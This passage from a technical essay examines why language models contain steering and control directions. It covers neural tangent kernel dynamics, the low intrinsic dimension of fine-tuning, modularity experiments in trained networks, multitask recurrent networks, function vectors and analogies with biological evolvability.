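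Silent alignment needs small starting weights and whitened data, meaning inputs transformed so that their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without whitening, the kernel's directions have to keep changing while the loss falls. Text is far from whitened, so language models probably don't show silent alignment in its exact form.

The results are less clear-cut for image classifiers under ordinary training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a 20-layer network. It changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data, and within four passes it performed three times as well as the initial kernel. They then trained the network normally up to some point and held $J$ fixed from there on. Switching after 15% to 45% of training was enough to match the performance of normal training. The kernel kept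 changing at a steady rate in normal training, but this later change added little to performance.

The kernel changes direction as well as size early in training. Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, had already found that its leading eigenvectors move towards the target function. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) scaled the initial kernel up to the size of the final one to test whether growth alone could explain fast learning. Training with the enlarged kernel was still slower than real training.

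So the easy directions tend to turn towards the task, much as the gene interactions did in the simulation by Kounios and colleagues. In both cases, improving now makes later change easier as a by-product.

### How few directions does fine-tuning need?

If pretraining has already made useful directions easy, fine-tuning should need few adjustments. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few. They froze a pretrained model's weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}_0$ and trained only a short list of $d$ numbers, which a fixed random map $P$ turned into a change to all the weights:

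$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\theta}_0 + P(\boldsymbol{\theta}_d)$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which training reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, it was about 200 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing and about 800 on a larger set of question pairs. For BERT-Base, a smaller and weaker model, the corresponding values were about 1,600 and 8,000.

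They also trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps on six tasks. The intrinsic dimension kept falling throughout pretraining, even though the model never trained on those tasks. It was generally lower in larger models. Both trends fit the idea that pretraining makes a model easier to redirect without anyone selecting for this.

However, the method uses random directions, so it cannot show that fine-tuning depends on a few special ones. In three-dimensional space, for example, if the good solutions fill a plane, a line in a random direction will almost always reach them. Likewise, a low intrinsic dimension shows that good solutions are plentiful, but it does not show that different tasks share the same easy directions.

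Later work has examined the updates directly. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and learns a limited-rank addition to each weight matrix. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* measured the stable rank of these additions, which indicates how many directions carry most of the change. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's separate directions, divided by the largest squared strength. An update with strengths 3, 1 and 1 has rank three but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2. As the allowed rank increased, the stable rank grew much more slowly and stayed within a narrow range.

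*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) reports that when a small transformer is trained from scratch, one direction accounts for most of the movement of its weights away from their starting values. This bears only indirectly on the kernel, because it describes the path the weights took and doesn't show which other changes would have been easy.

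### The rescaling hypothesis

Fruit of Preterition proposes that pretraining fixes the kernel's directions and fine-tuning only strengthens or weakens them, because learning a new direction is slow and needs the enormous scale of pretraining. If this were true, a single direction that controls refusal would be unsurprising, because post-training would build refusal by strengthening something the base model already had. The hypothesis also makes predictions about emergent misalignment, which provide a separate test of it.

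The argument rests on how a symmetric matrix changes. Let $\mathbf{u}_\mu$ be the kernel's eigenvectors, $\lambda_\mu$ their eigenvalues, and $V$ the rate at which training changes the kernel. Then

$$\dot{\lambda}_\mu = \mathbf{u}_\mu^{\mathsf T}V\mathbf{u}_\mu, \qquad \dot{\mathbf{u}}_\mu = \sum_{\nu\neq\mu}\frac{\mathbf{u}_\nu^{\mathsf T}V\mathbf{u}_\mu}{\lambda_\mu - \lambda_\nu}\,\mathbf{u}_\nu,$$

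where a dot means a rate of change. The second formula divides by the gap between eigenvalues, so a direction turns slowly if its strength is very different from the others.

In the refusal example, suppose training raises the first entry of $K$ from 5 to 5.6. The eigenvalues rise from 8 and 2 to about 8.3 and 2.3, and the eigenvectors turn by only 3 degrees. If the off-diagonal entries were 0.05 instead of 3, the eigenvalues would start almost equal, at 5.05 and 4.95, and the same change would turn the eigenvectors by about 40 degrees. The argument can therefore explain why a few dominant directions barely turn, but it doesn't apply to the many weak directions with similar strengths.

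The post also claims that directions turn about 10,000 times more slowly than their strengths change. It calls this an observation but gives no measurement or source. The number also depends on the units. If you record the outputs in units a tenth as large, their values become ten times bigger and the entries of $K$ become 100 times bigger. The eigenvectors turn at the same rate, but the eigenvalues change 100 times as fast, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes a million. Measuring changes in strength as percentages avoids this problem. In the example, the larger eigenvalue rose by about 4% while the directions turned by 0.05 radians, so neither change was much faster than the other.

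*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports nearly the opposite of the claim. In networks trained on 200 examples, larger learning rates shifted the target's alignment towards the kernel's leading eigenvectors, while the relative sizes of the eigenvalues barely changed. This result rules out a general law that strengths always change faster, but it does not show what happens in fine-tuning, because the networks were trained from scratch.

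The comparison of training lengths is also uncertain. The post assumes that fine-tuning uses orders of magnitude less compute than pretraining. That is true of many small runs, but Olmo 3's post-training took about a fifth as long as its earlier stages.

Fruit of Preterition also extends the idea to reinforcement learning, more tentatively. Developers often penalise a model for straying too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal result under this penalty is

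$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/c},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. If an answer starts at 10%, earns a reward of 1 while the alternative earns 0, and $c$ is 0.5, its probability rises to 45%. An answer that starts at zero stays there. Training of this kind therefore reweights existing answers. But this is a statement about outputs, and a network could produce the new probabilities either by strengthening old directions or by forming new ones.

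### Do the useful directions stay put?

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, tested a closely related idea, that each task has its own fixed low-dimensional plane in weight space. They trained a small transformer on four tasks with strings of digits, including copying and sorting. Then they trained it on one task until it forgot another, and retrained it on all four for 100 steps. The retraining restored the lost task, so they could compare the weight change it produced with the plane.

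They defined the plane by the leading directions of the task's gradients. Over the 100 steps, the plane's overlap with its original position fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. This was still far above the overlap between random planes, but most of the original orientation was gone. Ordinary training brought accuracy on the lost task back to 30%, while training with every step confined to the original plane brought it to only 10%.

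When the experiment was repeated with LoRA on GPT-2 and a smaller version of that model, the plane at the start of recovery contained about 15% of the change that restored the lost task, while the directions of the first ten recovery steps contained about 77%. The useful change was therefore low-dimensional, but most of it could not be found from the gradients at the starting point.

This counts against fixed task planes, but less clearly against fixed kernel directions. The gradient is $J^{\mathsf T}\nabla_z\mathcal{L}$, so it can change direction when the errors change, even if $J$ doesn't. In the refusal example, suppose the first output is 1 too low and the second is correct. Training raises both, because they are linked. By the time the error they share has shrunk to a tenth, the first output is 0.33 too low and the second is 0.23 too high. The second output now has to be lowered, although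 the kernel hasn't changed. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove a general version of this point for a loss with constant curvature, where the training path usually doesn't stay along a single direction.

One result from the GPT-2 experiments fits drift less well. When the researchers forced training to stay in the starting plane, accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the 6.0 points from unrestricted LoRA. They do not draw conclusions about geometry from this test, because confining training to the plane also changes the path it takes.

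Drift is difficult to measure in large models. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) studied optimisers that save memory by keeping only the leading directions of the gradient, 128 in the main experiment. These directions differed between updates by 0.74 of the maximum, but directions computed from two halves of a single batch at the same step differed by almost as much, 0.73. Only about 39 of the 128 were reproducible. The rest had nearly equal strengths, so the gap formula predicts that small disturbances will turn them.

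A test of drift therefore needs two estimates from the same step as a baseline. Sampling noise is also a problem for Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradients of a task spanned fewer directions than random vectors would, but in the 7-billion-parameter model this difference disappeared.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Pretraining strongly influences which changes are easy, and a few dominant directions may remain stable during fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning can only rescale these directions. Researchers can get better evidence by extracting the control directions from checkpoints at different stages of training and tracking how they develop.

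### From weights to activations

Even a complete theory of the kernel would not explain steering vectors, because the kernel describes changes to weights and a steering vector changes activations. The two are related through the chain rule. For the weights of one layer, $J$ splits into two factors:

$$J = BF, \qquad K = B\,F F^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T}.$$

$F$ describes how the layer's activation $\mathbf{h}$ responds to changes in its weights, and $B$ describes how the output responds to changes in $\mathbf{h}$. Adding a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ to $\mathbf{h}$ changes the output by about $B\mathbf{v}$, which doesn't depend on $F$. A behaviour can be easy to both train and steer because the output is sensitive to an activation. It can also be easy to train because small changes to the weights move that activation a long way, but this doesn't make it easy to steer.

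Consider one output and an activation with two numbers, where

$$B = (4,\; 1), \qquad FF^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both numbers contribute 16 to the kernel, so they matter equally for training. But changing the first number moves the output four times as far as changing the second by the same amount. A gradient step that raises the output shifts the activation in proportion to $FF^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T} = (4, 16)$, whereas the most efficient steering vector points along (4, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so the one from training would also work as a steering vector, but less efficiently.

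Both $B$ and $F$ also vary from prompt to prompt, so a training step usually shifts each prompt's activation differently. A single steering vector works on all the prompts only if these shifts share a large component. The kernel equation does not guarantee this shared component, which is the main thing a theory of control directions has to explain.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko provide some direct evidence that the theory can carry over to gradient descent. They took one gradient step on true and false statements in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged the resulting shift in activations, and compared it with the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The cosine similarity peaked at about 0.58 in the later layers, whereas two random vectors would have a similarity close to zero. Adding the averaged shift to the original model's activations steered the model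 much as the difference in means did, and raised accuracy by up to 10 points. With a learning rate ten times as large, the similarity collapsed, presumably because the step was too big for the linear approximation.

This result comes from one model and one task. They also built steering vectors from random weight changes that happened to improve a task, but those results were less consistent. In OLMo-7B, one such vector raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 1.2 points but lowered it on other tasks by an average of 17 points. So a steering vector can sometimes reproduce the benefit of a weight change, but it may also affect much more than the intended behaviour.

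### One network instead of a population

Lande's equation describes a population, where selection acts on differences between individuals. Ordinary training has only one network. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that this difference matters less than one might expect. In their scheme, a single network repeatedly receives a random mutation $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight. The network keeps the mutation with probability

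$$\min\!\big(1,\; e^{-c\,[\mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\theta}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) - \mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\theta})]}\big),$$

which is 1 if the loss falls and shrinks as the loss rises. The constant $c$ sets how strict the selection is. If the mutations are small, the average change per step is $-\tfrac{1}{2}c\sigma^2\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $c\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise.

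Blind mutation and selection can therefore follow the gradient without a population and without anyone computing it. But Whitelam and colleagues restrict the result to this simple scheme, which excludes populations whose members exchange genes and mutations that change a network's architecture.

One explanation of evolvability, competition between lineages, doesn't apply to a single training run, because there is no population. Developers do choose between runs, but mostly for performance rather than evolvability. The associative-learning explanation applies better, because Kounios and colleagues modelled a single genotype rather than a population.

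### Gradients instead of mutations

Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent computes each weight's effect and adjusts all the weights at once. This makes training far more efficient, but it weakens Fruit of Preterition's argument that weak pathways gain from a shared middle, because a weak pathway doesn't need to join others to receive a signal.

Gradient descent is also noisy, because a gradient is exact only for the examples in the current batch. Thomas found that two halves of a batch shared fewer than a third of their leading directions, so the choice of examples can matter a lot. Batch noise might therefore set a threshold like the one that population size sets for selection. But averaging over many steps can recover a weak signal, and no one has shown that the biological formula for the threshold applies.

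### A mostly unchanging environment

The simulations that produced switches usually kept each goal fixed for many generations before changing it. Pretraining, by contrast, usually draws its text from a shuffled mixture whose overall make-up changes little. Every batch contains different problems, but the network never has to adapt to one kind for thousands of steps and then to another. Midtraining and post-training change the goal only a few times, and each change starts a new stage rather than returning to an earlier one.

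One could instead treat each prompt as a small environment. A language model must use the same weights to continue recipes, legal contracts and code. These tasks vary but have parts in common, and the model has to handle them all simultaneously. The closer biological comparison may therefore be an animal that responds to changing conditions during its lifetime, rather than a lineage that evolves from one set of conditions to the next. Experiments on networks are needed to test whether simultaneous variety is enough to produce modules.

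### Does the analogy add anything?

Some critics reject evolutionary analogies for AI altogether. Their best-known target is the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of the prediction point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a tiny stretch of evolutionary time. The critics answer that the cause was specific to evolution. A brain that updates twice a second makes more than a billion updates in 20 years, but before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Culture let people pass some of it on, so a huge amount of learning was no longer wasted. The critics argue that AI training has no comparable waste, since developers put most of their computing into one large model and keep the result.

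Their general rule is that an analogy is evidence only if the mechanism behind it also operates in AI. Otherwise, it is better to study the training equations directly. The correspondence between $\mathbf{G}$ and $K$ partly satisfies this rule because it comes from those equations and not from a surface resemblance. This also limits what biology contributes, because the equations can be studied without it, as Saxe, Atanasov and their colleagues did when they worked out how kernels align with tasks.

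Defenders of the comparison reply that the shared equation is only a starting point, and that the interesting evidence is the phenomena found in both systems. If evolved organisms and trained networks develop the same structure, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to DNA or gradient descent. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on phenomena that the kernel equations don't already predict. The clearest candidate is the effect of varied goals, because the kernel equations alone don't predict the modules and switches that appeared in the biological simulations.

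## Does training on varied tasks produce modules and switches?

In the biological simulations, networks became easy to redirect when their goals changed but were still made up of the same parts. A network that learns many tasks at once may develop similarly, because sharing computations between tasks takes fewer weights. Suppose 20 tasks each need 1,000 weights for a computation they have in common and 50 for one of their own. Solving them separately would take 20 × 1,050 = 21,000 weights. Sharing the common computation would take 1,000 + 20 × 50 = 2,000, plus a signal that selects which of the 20 task-specific parts to use.

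That signal can be very simple. Suppose a network receives a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and has to report $x$ in one task and $-x$ in another. Two neurons can do both, with a cue $c$ that is 1 for reporting $x$ and −1 for reporting $-x$:

$$y = \max(0,\; x + c) + \max(0,\; -x - c) - 1$$

For $x = 0.5$, a cue of 1 gives 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, and a cue of −1 gives 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The cue only adds a constant to each neuron's input, but that constant determines which neuron is active and so which computation runs. A researcher could turn the second task into the first by adding (2, −2) to the two neurons' inputs, and the same vector would work for every $x$.

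Predicting text has a similar structure. The boiling point of water appears in textbooks, recipes and product reviews. Storing the fact once takes less capacity than storing it separately for every kind of author. This works only if the model can infer from the preceding text who is writing, in what tone and for what purpose, since it isn't given that cue separately.

This argument predicts switches more directly than it predicts modules or easy fine-tuning, and a network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would mix up any modules made of individual numbers in an activation, but every control direction would still exist in rotated form. Easy fine-tuning also does not guarantee easy steering, as the kernel equations showed.

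### Repeating the changing-goals experiment

At the AI Safety Camp in 2022, Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq began a project on what selects for modularity. McDougall (2022) collects their posts in *Selection Theorems*. They first tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment, using simulated evolution like the original. They got non-modular networks whether the goal alternated or stayed fixed, and varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not change this.

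The failure is not decisive, because the team chose parents by a simpler method than the original and did not try the version with logic circuits. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes other simulations and an analytic model in which changing goals did produce modules. But the team pointed out that an effect supposed to explain modularity across nature should still appear after small changes to the set-up.

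They suggested that alternating between the same two goals may favour a network that is fine-tuned for that one switch but not necessarily modular. To avoid this, they proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same sub-tasks, so that no goal is repeated.

A reader of the posts then tried something close to this on an ordinary image-recognition task. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. In one condition, the network was always trained to predict their sum, $x + y$. In the other, it was trained to predict $ax + by$, with new random values of $a$ and $b$ every ten passes through the data, then the plain sum for the last ten of 100 passes. A modular network would process each digit separately, so replacing one digit should leave many activations unchanged. The average change in activations, relative to their size, was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the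 varying one, over about four runs each.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but the measure is crude because a large constant component in the activations would lower the score even if the network had no modules. Some runs with varying goals also failed to learn the task. This is very little evidence for a claim about gradient descent.

Another reader objected to the design itself. If a micro-organism lived for a week in a place with summers and winters, evolution would more likely produce one genome with a sensor that detects the season and triggers the right behaviour than rewrite the genome every six months. Someone replied that the sensor still selects between two states that share most of their parts, so the same logic applies. That seems right, but the switch would then be in the activations rather than the weights, which is also where it has to be in a language model.

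The project later reported that modular solutions to the retina task seemed to be "broader", meaning that small changes to the weights harm performance less. The team described this result as preliminary and gave no figures. If training favours broad solutions, it could produce modules even under a fixed goal.

### Modules among neurons

Researchers have measured modularity in trained networks more thoroughly than they have tested its causes. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into 12 groups with as little connection strength as possible between them. Their score, divided by 12, is roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, so a lower score means a more modular network.

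They compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within every layer. A network with a few strong weights divides into groups more easily than one with uniform weights, whatever it has learned, and the shuffled copies control for this. Most of the experiments used small image classifiers and included pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during the later part of training. Pruning acts a little like the connection cost in the simulations by Clune and colleagues.

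| Training task, with pruning | Strength leaving the group | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Random images, too many to memorise | 78% | 78% |
| Random images, memorised | 73% | 76% |
| Two digits of the same class | 74% | 75% |
| Two different digits, to be added | 71% | 77% |
| 512 polynomials with shared terms | 67% | 78% |

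Before training, the figure was about 86%. Pruning accounts for much of the fall, since it also lowers the figure for the shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, widened the gap between real and shuffled networks. This is surprising, because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on only a few others. A penalty on the total size of the weights had the opposite effect and left pruned digit classifiers far less modular than their shuffled copies.

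The experiments with random images show that modularity accompanies learning, rather than training alone. With 60,000 randomly labelled images, the network could not learn the labels and became no more modular than its shuffled copies. With only 3,000, it memorised them, and all ten networks trained without dropout were more modular than their shuffled copies. But random labels have no sub-tasks for different goals to share, and the networks that memorised them were about as modular as those that learned real digits, so varied tasks with common parts can't be the whole explanation.

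Task structure did make some difference. Adding two digits and keeping only the last digit of the sum lets a network process each half of the image separately. This task produced a larger gap than one where both halves showed the same class. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the gap was only slightly larger. The polynomial network fits the theory best because its 512 outputs were all sums of the same few terms. However, there was no matching task without shared terms to compare it with.

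Simply mixing two kinds of input did not produce the expected gain in modularity. Filan and colleagues trained networks on both digits and pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If each kind of input got its own region, the network should have been more modular than one trained on either kind alone, with a smaller share of connection strength leaving each group. The share was 66%, compared with 61% for lines alone and 74% for digits alone.

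They could also make a network much more modular by strengthening connections within randomly chosen groups before training. After training and pruning on digits, only 48% of the connection strength led out of a group, with no loss of accuracy. The starting weights can matter more than the task, as with the bow-ties of Itoh and colleagues.

All these effects are modest. The first version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called the trained networks "still rather monolithic" in an absolute sense. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, pruning did not make small networks more modular than shuffled versions of themselves. Large ones trained on a million-image benchmark were reliably more modular than their shuffled versions, but the 50-layer network's score differed by only about 1.5%. The Selection Theorems team also relayed Filan's warning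 that the researchers found no more modularity than chance would produce when they repeated their experiments with a different measure.

Dense connections within a group of neurons do not show that the group has a specific function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups did by removing them and by checking whether the neurons in each group responded to the same features. The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones. Unusually many were also important for accuracy, but the average group was not always more important than a random one.

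A stronger penalty on connections can produce modules that are easier to interpret. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), agents trained by reinforcement learning to move around a simple world developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the penalty increased. Past a threshold, performance collapsed. Without a penalty like this, networks trained by gradient descent may not learn the parts of a task separately, even when doing so would help. *On the specialization of neural modules* proves that, on a family of simple datasets, networks without built-in modules never learn the fully systematic solution, although they could represent it. Built-in modules help only if they match the structure of the data perfectly.

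Language models may be more modular than these small networks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons involved in 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks used overlapping neurons in the models if they depend on the same brain network in humans, and distinct neurons if they don't. Varied training should produce this pattern if the theory is right, but the pattern would also appear if related tasks simply contained related words. Researchers would need a model trained on less varied text to tell how much the variety contributes.

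The number of modules found can depend on the method. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 or 20 groups, a number the researchers chose. The groups were interpretable at each setting, but the single programming module found with 10 groups became several specialised ones with 20, and a writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing.

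### A task cue that selects shared dynamics

The clearest evidence for switches comes from recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained each network on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. The recurrent neurons formed clusters with different specialities. The networks could also perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks.

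Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, worked out how such networks change task. Leaving out noise, the activity $\mathbf{h}$ of their networks follows

$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = -\mathbf{h} + \sigma\big(W_{\text{rec}}\mathbf{h} + W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the input, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the rest are trained weights. Part of $\mathbf{u}$ is a list of 15 numbers, one per task, with a 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. Multiplying it by $W_{\text{in}}$ picks out one column, so each task cue adds one fixed vector to the neurons' input for as long as the task lasts. This is much like adding a steering vector.

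They looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that the network stays in once it reaches them. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction. In the "anti" version, it had to respond in the opposite direction. Networks trained on both tasks stored the direction in a single ring of fixed points, with each position on the ring standing for one direction. The task cue acted before this, while the stimulus was present. It slightly moved an unstable fixed point, and the activity then moved to one side for the first task and to the other side for the anti version.

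The cue therefore specifies very little about the response, which Gerhart and Kirschner call weak linkage. Training also interleaved batches of the two tasks, so a network can acquire a switch like this without long periods of training on each task alone. That removes one doubt about applying the theory to pretraining, where all kinds of text are mixed together.

Networks may not share computations to save weights, though. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times as large, without noise, expecting that ample resources might lead to separate solutions, but the networks still shared fixed points between tasks. One possible reason is that both tasks train a shared computation, so gradient descent finds it sooner than two separate ones.

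The networks in these experiments reused the same dynamics under every design the researchers tried, but clusters of neurons carried those dynamics only when activations had to be positive. Removing a cluster harmed particular parts of tasks. The networks could also reuse their existing dynamics to learn new tasks quickly, so switches and easy retraining did appear together here.

Two things limit the comparison with language models. First, the researchers supplied the cue as a separate input, so they built in a single direction per task, and training determined only how the network used it. Second, a network does not need a switch if the rest of its input determines what to do. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 networks each learned five choice tasks. The task cue became largely redundant for four of the tasks, which shared most of their activity patterns. It remained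 critical only for the fifth, where the options arrived one after another and the network had to remember them.

### Modules that no single neuron belongs to

A network can keep two computations separate even if every neuron takes part in both, because each module can be a direction that combines several neurons. Suppose two tasks depend on separate quantities $p$ and $q$, and two neurons have the activities $p + q$ and $p - q$. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But ablating the direction (1, 1) removes $p$ and leaves $q$ untouched, and ablating (1, −1) does the reverse.

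Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such modules in networks trained on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues. They compared two tasks: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They counted a split as modular if removing each part harmed a different task and spared the other, and scored how cleanly each split separated the tasks.

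When the nonlinearity kept activations positive, dividing the neurons into groups gave a score of 0.59. When activations could also be negative, the same method scored 0.00, and searching for a better division of neurons raised the score to only 0.08. Rotating the activation space first raised it to 0.37, and allowing directions that are not at right angles raised it to 0.47. The network had seemed to have no modules because the researchers had looked for them in groups of neurons instead of in directions.

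This sense of modularity is the most relevant to control directions, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. It is also an easier test to pass, because a search over all rotations has far more candidates than a search over groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the damage on new trials. However, the two tasks had no computation in common, so the result shows that a network can keep unrelated tasks separate but leaves open whether it divides related tasks into shared and separate parts. Their experiments on language and vision models also found separate subspaces for syntax and meaning, and for content and style, but they judged those subspaces by which examples ended up close together. That tests whether the information can be read from a subspace, not whether the subspace controls behaviour.

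Varied tasks may also explain why one direction works in many contexts. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* studied networks that had to make many classifications of the same inputs. The networks developed abstract representations, which encode each variable in much the same way regardless of the values of the others. For example, if changing an object's colour shifts the activation by the same vector for a cup as for a car, a researcher can compute that vector from cups and use it on cars. These representations appeared even when only a fraction of the tasks were closely related to the underlying variables. This result comes closer to explaining steering vectors than any measurement of modules does, although the experiments did not involve language models.

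### Function vectors

Language models contain something like the recurrent networks' task cue, but they infer it from the prompt. For example, a capable model will continue "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late", because it has inferred that the task is to give opposites. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that a model represents such a task as a compact vector, now usually called a function vector.

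*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the usual method of finding one. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. For each head, researchers average its output over many prompts for the same task. They also spoil some prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might be followed by "short" and the model can no longer infer the task. A head gets a high score if inserting its average output into a spoiled prompt makes the correct answer more likely. In the paper, each head's score is averaged over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

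The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar{\mathbf{o}}$ of the selected heads $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{\mathbf{o}}_a^{\,t}$$

When a researcher adds the vector for a task, such as giving antonyms, to the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of an unrelated prompt, the model performs the task without having seen any examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes this result in GPT-J and other large models. The same vector has to produce "cold" for "hot" and "short" for "tall", so it can't contain the answers. It selects a computation that the model already has, much as the gene *eyeless* started the growth of an eye on a fly's leg.

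A small set of heads carries vectors for many tasks, which also looks like a bow-tie. The method encourages this impression, though, because averaging the scores over 37 tasks favours heads that serve many tasks over heads that serve only one.

Function vectors can form in small models trained without natural language. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression problems. Each prompt contained examples of a hidden rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new number. Task vectors formed without any training aimed at producing them. In a three-layer model, the activations for different tasks had begun to form separate clusters by the third layer, though the clusters overlapped considerably.

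*Attention Mean Fields* constructs the vectors differently. It predicts each head's average behaviour and uses the deviation from that prediction on a given task, instead of the head's raw output. This is similar to a difference in means, which also subtracts what the activations have in common.

Function vectors are the evidence that best matches the argument from text prediction. The training tasks are varied, the model has to infer the cue, and adding a vector redirects the model. But these experiments include only models trained on varied tasks. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on more and less varied tasks and compare how well a single added vector can redirect each one.

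### Selecting networks for easy fine-tuning

Ordinary training does not reward a network for being easy to retrain, but Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) did in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They evolved small networks that had to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. In every generation, they trained each of 100 networks by gradient descent for 100 passes through the data and selected the three that then performed best. The next generation inherited those three networks' initial weights, from before this training, plus a little random noise, so selection could favour weights that learn well without passing on anything the networks had learned.

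After 4,000 generations, the networks' error before the final training was no lower than at the start. But fine-tuning them on the facts took only 148 passes, about an eleventh of the 1,597 needed for a network with no evolutionary history.

It is not clear that selection caused this. In eLife's published reviews, one reviewer asked for a baseline with the same brief training and noise but no selection. The amount of noise strengthens this objection. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 generations of noise would typically shift a weight by 0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63, about ten times the typical starting weight.

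Larger starting weights can speed up learning by themselves. In the two-layer model of Saxe and colleagues, making the weights ten times as large makes the starting strength $u$ a hundred times as large. If $u$ starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, a mode of strength 1 reaches half its final value in about a third of the time. Noise could therefore explain some of the improvement in the evolved networks, but they had a different nonlinearity, so this calculation does not show that noise explains all of it.

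Another reviewer pointed out that the method closely resembles existing "meta-learning" algorithms, which search for starting weights that improve quickly with a few steps of training. Like Midler and Pan Vazquez's method, those algorithms explicitly reward ease of learning. Their success shows that a search can find such weights, but not that pretraining, which only rewards prediction, will find them as a by-product.

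The experiment also used a single set of facts, so it did not test the effect of varied tasks. The reviewer who asked for the baseline suggested evolving the networks on a range of tasks and then measuring how fast they learn a particular one. If that task were new but made of familiar parts, this would be the gradient-descent version of the test that Parter and colleagues gave their circuits.

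## Do simpler explanations do the job without biology?

Machine learning's explanations for control directions don't rely on changing goals or a comparison with organisms. The directions might follow from the task of predicting the next word, or from the transformer's design. Refusal might be a shortcut that needs only one bit of information, or a choice the model makes at a single token. If these mechanisms can explain why control is linear, why it takes so few dimensions and why its effects are so broad, there is little need for evolvability as an explanation.

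### Linearity from predicting the next word

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive it from the way language models are trained. In their model, text depends on hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word is royal or masculine. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is masculine, so the word could be "king" or "queen".

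The network computes a vector $f(x)$ for each context $x$ and stores a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$. As in a real language model, the probability of a token is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y')\big)}.$$

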